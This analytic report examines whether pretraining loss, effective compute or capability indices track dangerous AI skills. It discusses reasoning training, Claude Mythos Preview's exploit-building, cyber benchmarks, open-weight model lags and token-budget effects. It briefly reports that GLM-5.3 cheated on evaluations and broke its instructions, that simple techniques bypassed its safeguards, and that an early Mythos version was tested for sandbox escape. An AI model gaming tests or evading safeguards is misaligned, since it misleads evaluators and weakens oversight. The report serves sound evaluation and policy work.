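In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released figures that help with this last problem. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training (Cotra and Denain 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports how Kaplan paired the losses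 with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The last column below adds scores from Epoch's public index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 | 130 |
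| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 | 142 |

"Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is an informal name for the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet. The two companies measure loss on different data, so comparing loss makes sense only between models from the same company.

o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher on the AECI. o3 scores another 6.5 points higher with a loss only 0.002 lower. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, so 0.002 is about a month's progress. GPT-4.5 is the opposite case. Its loss is 0.026 below o3's, worth more than a year of progress at that rate, yet it scores 12 points lower.

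Pretraining loss therefore fails the equal-score test, even as a guide to general ability. Two OpenAI models with the same loss, 0.904, have capability index scores of 127 and 142.5. Raw training compute has the same problem, since OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with several times as much compute as o3, the more capable model. Loss also puts GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order, but this matters less for the ranking test because loss and ability have both improved over the years. These comparisons don't test the capability index itself. The AECI measures general ability, so Kaplan's pairs don't show whether two models with the same index score are equally dangerous.

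Anthropic's choice of tests can't explain the pattern, because the public index gives nearly the same scores. (The two have since drifted apart. In the discussion that Lifland (2026) opened in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, contributors put Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4 on the AECI and 173 on the public index.)

Kaplan concludes that a model with low loss, meaning one that predicts text well, tends to be fairly capable after almost any sensible later training, but that later training can also make it much more capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that ability at a fixed loss has kept rising among open models too. Earlier research had made loss look like a better guide to capability. Du et al. (2024) found that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, did equally well on a range of tasks if they had the same pretraining loss. Those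 models shared a data source, architecture and tokenization method. GPT-4o and o1 differ in what OpenAI did after pretraining, which that experiment did not vary.

The same figures make Ho and Berg's estimate more credible. The model o3 started from, whichever it was, was hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting OpenAI's code. The three Claude models also fit Ho and Berg's assumption that 3.7 Sonnet was much like 3.5 Sonnet before its reasoning training. Equal losses make it unlikely that better pretraining produced most of the improvement, though they don't prove that two pretrained models are identical.

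### Training or longer thinking

The scores in the table reflect both the changes that reasoning training made to the models and the much longer text those models wrote before answering. Epoch's public score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes from runs with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord argues that most of the gain came from longer chains of thought. Ord plotted Epoch's data on Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with scores against the number of tokens used. On mathematics problems from a version of AIME, 3.7 Sonnet's scores lay close to a straight line when tokens were on a logarithmic scale, rising from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times as many tokens. 3.6 Sonnet lay only slightly below that line, so reasoning training had added a modest amount at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the improvement came from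 chains about 30 times as long, which adds about 44 points on a line that rises 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1.01 times as much to train in total as their base models, while using them at full strength cost about 30 times as much per task.

Ord also draws on charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On the o1 charts, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from 20% to 80%, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The o3 chart is fairly consistent with this, since a 10,000-fold increase took the score from about 26% to 88%. Such an increase was feasible only because reinforcement learning started from so little compute. A tenfold increase in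 reinforcement learning raises total training compute by about 9% when reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining, but multiplies it by 5.5 when the two start out equal. xAI suggested that it had already reached equal amounts with Grok 4 in July 2025.

Ho and Berg used the same data on the Claude models and divided the gain roughly evenly between training and longer thinking. Because the two multiply, a tenfold total gain would be about threefold from each. Part of their disagreement with Ord is over how to classify the benefit of extra tokens. Even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg count the benefit of those extra tokens as training, while Ord compares the models at equal length and counts it as thinking. On Ord's own line, the extra tokens would be worth 9 to 14 percentage points.

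Neither way of dividing the gain works very well, because most of it needs both reasoning training and longer chains of thought. Ord accepts that the training allowed the model to make good use of much longer chains. There is no reason to expect that the older model would have gained the same 44 points if a developer had simply let it write 30 times as much. A regulator who learned that thinking accounted for most of the improvement could wrongly conclude that the training mattered little, and that any model might do as well if allowed to write more.

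Ord's comparisons between model generations also suggest that training effects accumulate. o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same result, and GPT-5 needs about a third as many as o3. If both ratios held on a task like AIME, GPT-5 could match o1 with about a ninth of the tokens. With equal tokens, it would score almost 30 points higher than o1 in the middle of the scale.

Ord's forecast has held up less well than his analysis of the first reasoning models. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps from reinforcement learning that took little compute, after which longer thinking would be the main way left to turn compute into better results. Better training methods could evidently still improve models more than he supposed. Cotra and Denain have since found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed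 training most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

If even half the gain from GPT-4o to o3 depends on longer thinking, a model's ability depends partly on how much compute someone uses on each task, which no measure of training can include. In cyber tests, the token budget can change the result considerably.

### One change of pace per laboratory

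Reasoning training also affected the overall trend, with the top ECI score rising nearly twice as fast from April 2024, by Epoch's estimate. The evidence that the pace changed is fairly strong. When Epoch repeatedly resampled its data, two lines beat a single line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity. The size of the change is less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

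The date of the break does not fit reasoning training neatly, because its 90% interval ends in August 2024, a few weeks before o1-preview came out. Epoch required its two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in late 2024 would make the estimated break earlier. But some of the rise predates reasoning models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model from May 2024, scored 132, compared with 127 for the best model a month earlier, although the uncertainty around both scores is wide.

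Epoch AI also found that, from September 2024, the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. The non-reasoning figure probably understates what ordinary training could have achieved, because the leading developers had moved their effort elsewhere.

In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's change of pace came from OpenAI. The slope of OpenAI's own trend roughly doubled in 2024, and its models dominated the frontier for a while afterwards. Anthropic's slope showed no such change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, when many observers credited AI coding agents with speeding up research. nostalgebraist suspects a simpler cause, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

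The public scores support the first part of this account. OpenAI's score rose 2.5 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then almost 22 in the fifteen months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic's rose about 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 13 a year from there to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so its pace hardly changed.

The explanation for the later break is much less certain. Anthropic was already using reasoning training in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7 AECI points more than its predecessor with nearly the same loss. nostalgebraist's account therefore works only if Anthropic greatly expanded this training later that year, and the company hasn't published the figures that would show whether it did. Two laboratories with one break each are also too few to tell whether the later break came from the same method arriving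 late or from a new cause.

The industry trend poorly predicts when a particular company will reach a given level. A forecaster who applied the faster post-2024 slope to Anthropic would have overestimated the company's progress at first and underestimated it later.

### Reasoning training as part of effective compute

Defenders of effective compute can reply that none of this counts against their measure, because effective compute includes the efficiency of methods, and reasoning training is a method. On this view, o1 has much more effective compute than GPT-4o, so we should expect its scores to be higher.

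The reply fails if developers infer efficiency from how well pretrained models predict text, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did, because o1 and GPT-4o then have the same effective compute. It works if they measure efficiency on finished models, but the result then depends on the task. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that OpenAI trained GPT-4o with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On GPQA Diamond, where the efficiency gain was ninefold, o1 has an effective compute of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On personal writing, where it hardly improved, o1 has about the same effective compute as GPT-4o. A rule that required new safety tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute would therefore apply to o1 if developers used GPQA Diamond, but not if they used personal writing.

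The gain from reasoning training also depends on how long the model is allowed to think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to gain more when Ho and Berg gave it a bigger token budget, so one set of parameters would have several values of effective compute.

Developers could avoid choosing a task by averaging over many, as a capability index does. Effective compute would then be the index in different units, and the error for any single dangerous skill could still be large or small. Suppose reasoning training brings an average gain of 10 across the index but a gain of 40 in exploiting software flaws. The average then understates progress on exploits by a factor of four. By the rough conversion to index points, that is a residual of about 5 points, or four months at the recent pace, which a safety buffer could cover. If the gain on exploits were 100 instead, the residual would be 9 points, or seven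 months. Both cases fall within Ho and Berg's range of 1 to 100.

This version of the measure also comes too late to help evaluators decide which models to test. They can estimate the gain from reasoning training only after the model exists and someone has decided how long it may reason, and by then they can test the dangerous skill directly.

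## Claude Mythos Preview and offensive cyber skill

Direct tests of cyber skill led Anthropic to withhold a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Because attackers could use the same skills, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation took part, and that Anthropic supplied $100 million in usage credits. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies.

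Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model had done in tests, although the company's formal safety policy did not require it. It is harder to establish whether the model's cyber skill had improved faster than its general ability, because it was also much better than its predecessors at many other things.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, such as code that lets a program write to the wrong part of memory. An exploit is a working way to use it, for example to run the attacker's own code on someone else's computer. Many vulnerabilities never lead to a serious attack because nobody manages to build an exploit for them, and a complete attack may have to combine several vulnerabilities.

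Observers disagreed about whether the model had improved more at finding flaws or at exploiting them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* identified the discovery of unknown flaws as the largest advance. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company had been most worried by the model's ability to build exploits and link them into complete attacks.

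One of Anthropic's tests supplies the flaws, so it measures only the skill of exploiting them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found crashes in Firefox 147, which Mozilla then fixed. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and asked each model to turn any of them into an exploit that ran its own code in the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's other defences removed. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, according to Wiblin in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

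The ratio of 181 to 2 exaggerates the difference, because nearly all the successful runs used the same two flaws. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws reliably, whereas Opus 4.6 exploited one unreliably.

### Seven months ahead on cyber benchmarks

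In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, using a modified version of its usual method. Most of the benchmarks measure how well models build exploits. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and gives partial credit for each stage an attack reaches. SCONE-Bench uses 405 financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers had exploited.

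Epoch then expressed each model's residual as a lead in months:

months ahead = 12 × (model's score − trend score on its release date) / points the trend gains per year

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The trend line starts in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, so these leads are in addition to any speedup that reasoning training had already produced.

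Some early comparisons had found no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which Epoch attributed to two causes. Both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not show a gap. Some testers had also used a version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development, which was about level with GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners was much stronger.

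### Doubts about the gain in finding flaws

No unsaturated benchmark measures how well a model finds flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at how many flaws companies were reporting. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had just given these organisations a lot of money to search for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones.

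Two other pieces of evidence favour the sceptics. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked in the world, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

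Curl is an unusually hard test of improvement, though, because earlier tools had already removed most of the flaws an AI model could find. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code is also easier than finding it in a large program where nobody knows whether there is one. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed to a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that no other model had found, though others might have been able to.

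Mozilla's figures help distinguish the model's contribution from that of the work around it. Firefox had about 25 security fixes a month in 2025. The monthly figure rose to about 65 in February and March 2026, when Mozilla and Anthropic were using Opus 4.6 with purpose-built software, and reached 423 in April. Wiblin roughly estimates that Mythos Preview found most of a batch of 271 in April. Both the software and the new model seem to have made a large difference, although the April search may also have been bigger.

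Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated the model's cyber skill at 50% and withdrew an earlier claim that it could break into almost any computer. Wiblin also argued that the size of the jump matters little for policy, because if older models could already find serious flaws, the danger had arrived sooner than people thought. The size of the jump does matter a good deal for judging whether cyber skill follows a general measure. If the sceptics are right about finding flaws, progress was uneven even within cybersecurity, because that skill rose steadily while another cyber skill jumped.

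Epoch similarly concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but not clearly much better than earlier models on the same budget. Its gains were clearer in avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Those gains depend partly on building exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. Its practice network, The Last Ones, imitates a company's systems. A full attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

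We can use these averages to check how much of the change was a threshold effect. Suppose every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then corresponds to a success rate of about 95% per step, and an average of 22 to nearly 98%, so the failure rate per step roughly halved. Under these assumptions, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview between four and five, but they finished none and three. Some steps are probably much harder than others, though with ten attempts each the shortfall could be chance. Either way, going from no completed attacks to three did not require a huge change in underlying skill.

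AISI soon received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower, although it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial equipment. A safety rule based on one result per named model would not have reflected this improvement.

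In both networks, the attacker starts with a foothold inside, nobody defends the systems during the attack, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI expected the scores to rise further with a larger token budget. Anthropic's system card reports that other outside testers tried an early version against a correctly configured, fully patched sandbox (a sealed-off computer for running untrusted programs), and the model found no new way out.

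### Whether general ability jumped too

If Mythos Preview was ahead of trend on everything, its lead on cyber would be weak evidence of anything specific to cyber. Anthropic's AECI offers a rough comparison with general progress. In the system card, Anthropic divided the rate of progress on the AECI after a breakpoint by the rate before it, and got a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three recent models served as the breakpoint. These ratios are a poor guide to the size of the jump. With the latest breakpoint, the rate after it depends on just two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, announced two months apart.

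The distance above the old trend is a steadier measure. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview lies about 5.8 points above it. Epoch's formula puts the model about 5 months ahead of the trend (12 × 5.8 / 13.6).

| | Cyber | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Epoch AI's Cyber ECI | Anthropic's AECI |
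| Models behind the trend line | Leading models from several companies | Anthropic's own best models |
| Mythos Preview's lead | About 7 months | About 5 months |
| Interval | 3 to 13 months | No interval in months, but wide error bars |

The two estimates are equally compatible with a general jump that raised cyber skill along with everything else and with a large extra gain in cyber. If the general lead was 5 months, Epoch's interval would allow Mythos Preview's cyber skill to be anywhere from 2 months behind its general ability to 8 months ahead. The error in Anthropic's figure widens this range. Anthropic warned that few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower its score.

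The trend lines also cover different companies and periods. Epoch's covers the industry's leading models since early 2025, while Anthropic's covers that company's own models over a longer period. Anthropic could therefore have been 5 months ahead of its own trend but a different number of months ahead of the industry's.

On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models is 14 points a year, so the expected gain was about 9 points. GPT-5.5 was therefore roughly on trend in general ability, assuming that GPT-5 was too, but about 3 months ahead on cyber. An error of 2 or 3 points in the general scores would eliminate most of that difference.

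Together, the two models suggest that cyber skill was 2 or 3 months further ahead than general ability in spring 2026. That is a residual of 2 to 4 index points, which a safety buffer of the size discussed earlier would cover. At the top of Epoch's interval, the residual for Mythos Preview would be about 9 points, which a ten-point buffer would barely cover.

Both calculations test for a sudden jump, but cyber skill could also have been gaining on general ability slowly. AISI measured the time horizon for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. For software engineering, AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from figures by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Cyber skill was therefore growing at about the same pace as software engineering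 skill, or slightly more slowly.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above AISI's cyber trend, but AISI could not say by how much because its tasks were no longer hard enough. Even with a low token limit, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours.

Claude Fable 5.2 makes a general jump more plausible. Opus 4.7 had been only 1 point above Anthropic's old trend, which made Mythos Preview look like an outlier. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the public index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Extending that trend from GPT-5 puts Fable 5.2 about 6 points above it, close to Mythos Preview's excess on the AECI. General ability had by then reached a level that the old trend predicted for several months later.

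### A by-product of coding and autonomy

Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these cyber skills. Its red team, which attacks the company's models to find dangers, called the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." This is plausible, because someone who understands a program well enough to repair it has much of the knowledge needed to attack it, and long attacks require the same persistence as long programming tasks.

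Outsiders can't fully check the account. The system card attributes Anthropic's faster progress to specific advances that its human researchers made without much help from AI, but it withholds the details. It also describes the training data only in general terms.

Even if Anthropic is right, cyber skill may not improve at the same rate as a general capability index. Such an index covers coding, reasoning and autonomy, but also factual knowledge and, in some benchmarks, the ability to interpret images. A developer that put most of its effort into coding and autonomy would raise cyber skill faster than the overall score, even without training on security tasks. A developer's intentions are therefore a poor guide to whether a capability will improve faster than the index. A regulator would learn more from separate scores for coding and long autonomous work.

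GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so anyone can download and run it. It is a cleaner case in one respect. Z.ai's August announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that the model uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training". The announcement's title called the model's cyber capabilities "emergent", so Z.ai's account resembles Anthropic's.

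The effect on cyber skill was large. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber skill, and Opus 4.6 could rarely build a Firefox exploit. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, but Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) at Epoch AI reached a similar result in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. The Epoch AI team gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and the model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

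A fix reveals where the flaw was, so this again tested exploiting flaws, not finding them. GLM-5.3's scores on other tests may also be somewhat inflated. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and therefore have the same pretraining loss, so a rule based on that loss would have treated them as equally dangerous. The case is weaker evidence against a rule based on a capability index, because Z.ai also advertised large gains in coding, which would have raised GLM-5.3's general score.

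### How long open models take to catch up

Comparing open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, is another way to look for a lead specific to cyber. Open models usually trail the best closed ones. If cyber skill followed general ability, they should be equally far behind on both. A longer lag on cyber would mean that an open model is less dangerous than a closed model with the same general score.

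Epoch AI's figures show open-weight models lagging further behind closed models in cyber than in general capability, but the two lags were measured at different times, so the gap may partly reflect the dates. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber scores that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI put the average lag on the general index at 4 months. That figure covers January to May 2026, whereas the cyber figure comes from October, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had raised the scores open models had to match.

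CAISI avoided this problem by testing one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on both general ability and cyber skill. It found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in general ability and to Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber skill. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about 6 months in general ability but only about 4 months in cyber skill, the reverse of the pattern in Epoch's figures. However, matching a model to its nearest equivalent is imprecise and can easily shift the estimated lag by a month or two.

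In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The general lag, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives as around 3 months in October 2025, grew slightly over roughly the same period. The two lags are now much closer, so open models seem to have caught up faster on cyber than in general.

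The newest comparison involves Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 3 December 2026, Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models' cyber skill on three new and better-protected networks. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The cyber lag is therefore about 4 months, or 5 if measured to the release of the weights.

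| Open models | Lag in general ability | Lag on cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | About 3 months (Epoch AI) | 6 to 10 months (AISI) |
| First half of 2026 | 4 months (Epoch AI) | 4 to 7 months (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months (CAISI) | About 4 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | No matching figure | 6 to 7 months (Lee and Barry) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months (Raschka) | About 4 to 5 months (AISI) |

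For 2026 open models, the lag in cyber skill differs from the lag in general capability by only a month or two, and not always in the same direction. In 2025, the extra lag in cyber skill was much larger, and a regulator who judged open models by their general scores would have overestimated their cyber skill by several months.

The lag also depends on the kind of cyber task. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from 4 months earlier on short tasks, but on the 32-step network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months before it. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got no further because it couldn't solve a security problem or because it lost track of the long task.

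AISI warned in July that past lags did not show whether open models would repeat the leap Mythos Preview had made. Fasano and colleagues answered that question with their findings on GLM-5.3, published in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

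## Gains from tools and test-time compute in cyber tests

A trained model's score on a cyber test can vary widely depending on how long it is allowed to work, which tools it has and how many attempts it gets. None of these changes its training compute or pretraining loss.

### Larger budgets for the same model

Evaluators usually stop an attempt after a set number of tokens or steps, mainly to save money. AISI and the security firm Irregular raised those limits and published the results in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each tested frontier models released up to November 2025 on part of its own private set of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each made up of one action by the model and the response to it. Because a model can only hold a limited amount of text at once, AISI's scaffold condensed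 earlier work during each attempt.

Success rates rose with the token budget for both older and newer models, but rose more for the newer ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These long attempts cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

The success rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

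Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which would be a gain of about 5 points per doubling.

A later AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested more models. It used results from 71 short hacking challenges and ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model had five attempts per challenge and learned whether its answer was right. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores understate what they could do.

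Gains in other fields varied widely. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. But the gain was only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, when the budget rose from 16 million to 30 million, and also 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, when it rose from 16,000 to 10 million. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. If so, a general index that includes subjects where extra compute helps little may understate how much a user can improve a model's cyber skill by raising the token budget.

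### One score is a point on a curve

A test with a fixed token budget measures one point on the curve that relates success to tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the fewest tokens any model used to solve a task rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. No model finished AISI's 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

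Comparing two models at a single low token budget can hide a jump in capability between them. Suppose an old model succeeds on 40% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains 3 points each time the budget doubles, while a new one starts at 42% and gains 6. At 50 million tokens, which is 4.3 doublings, the old model scores 53% and the new one 68%. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would report a difference of 2 points instead of 15.

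A low token budget can also exaggerate a jump in capability. If a new model can solve exactly the same tasks as the old one but needs a quarter of the tokens, it will look far better under a tight limit and no better under a generous one. Using a regression fitted to the hacking challenges, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a challenge of average difficulty. But efficiency was only part of the improvement. They also estimated that the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to be able to solve such a challenge at all, counting a challenge as solved only if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts.

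Comparisons at unequal budgets are even worse. OpenAI announced o3 with scores far above o1's on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) that the high-compute version of o3 had used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1, and that OpenAI had never shown the two models at the same cost.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast cyber capabilities are improving. For models released over about a year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time came from tests at 2.5 million tokens, a limit it chose to keep results comparable.

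### Converting a budget into months of progress

AISI's time horizons make it possible to estimate how much model progress a larger budget is worth. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The question is how long one would have to wait for a new model that reached 14 hours with only 2.5 million tokens:

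months of progress = log₂(horizon at high budget / horizon at low budget) × doubling time in months

A rise from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. But that doubling time was estimated before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives newer doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the lower budget, which reduce the 13 months to between 6 and 8.

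The security research firm Lyptus Research separately tested GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 million and 10 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the model's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours at 10 million.

| Models tested | Increase in budget | Increase in horizon | Assumed doubling time | Equivalent progress |
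|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models (AISI) | 20 times | 7 times | 67 to 91 days | 6 to 8 months |
| Leading models (AISI) | 20 times | 7 times | 4.7 months | 13 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 5 times | 3.4 times | 5.7 months | 10 months |

The conversion assumes that horizons at the low budget will keep doubling at the same pace and that the scaffold stays the same. It also relies on horizons that are hard to measure. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The 2-hour figure may be too low, since GPT-5.5 had solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens in AISI's May tests. If so, the larger budget is worth less than the table suggests.

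At the recent pace of 15 index points a year, even the low end of the range, 6 to 8 months of general progress, is about 8 to 10 points, which would use up nearly all of a safety rule's ten-point buffer. Thirteen months would be about 16 points.

### Scaffolds and tools

The scaffold determines what a model can do in the time its budget allows. Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare additions like scaffolds with more training. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. They reviewed tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and specialised training data. Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5, and many were above 20.

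| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original compute | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
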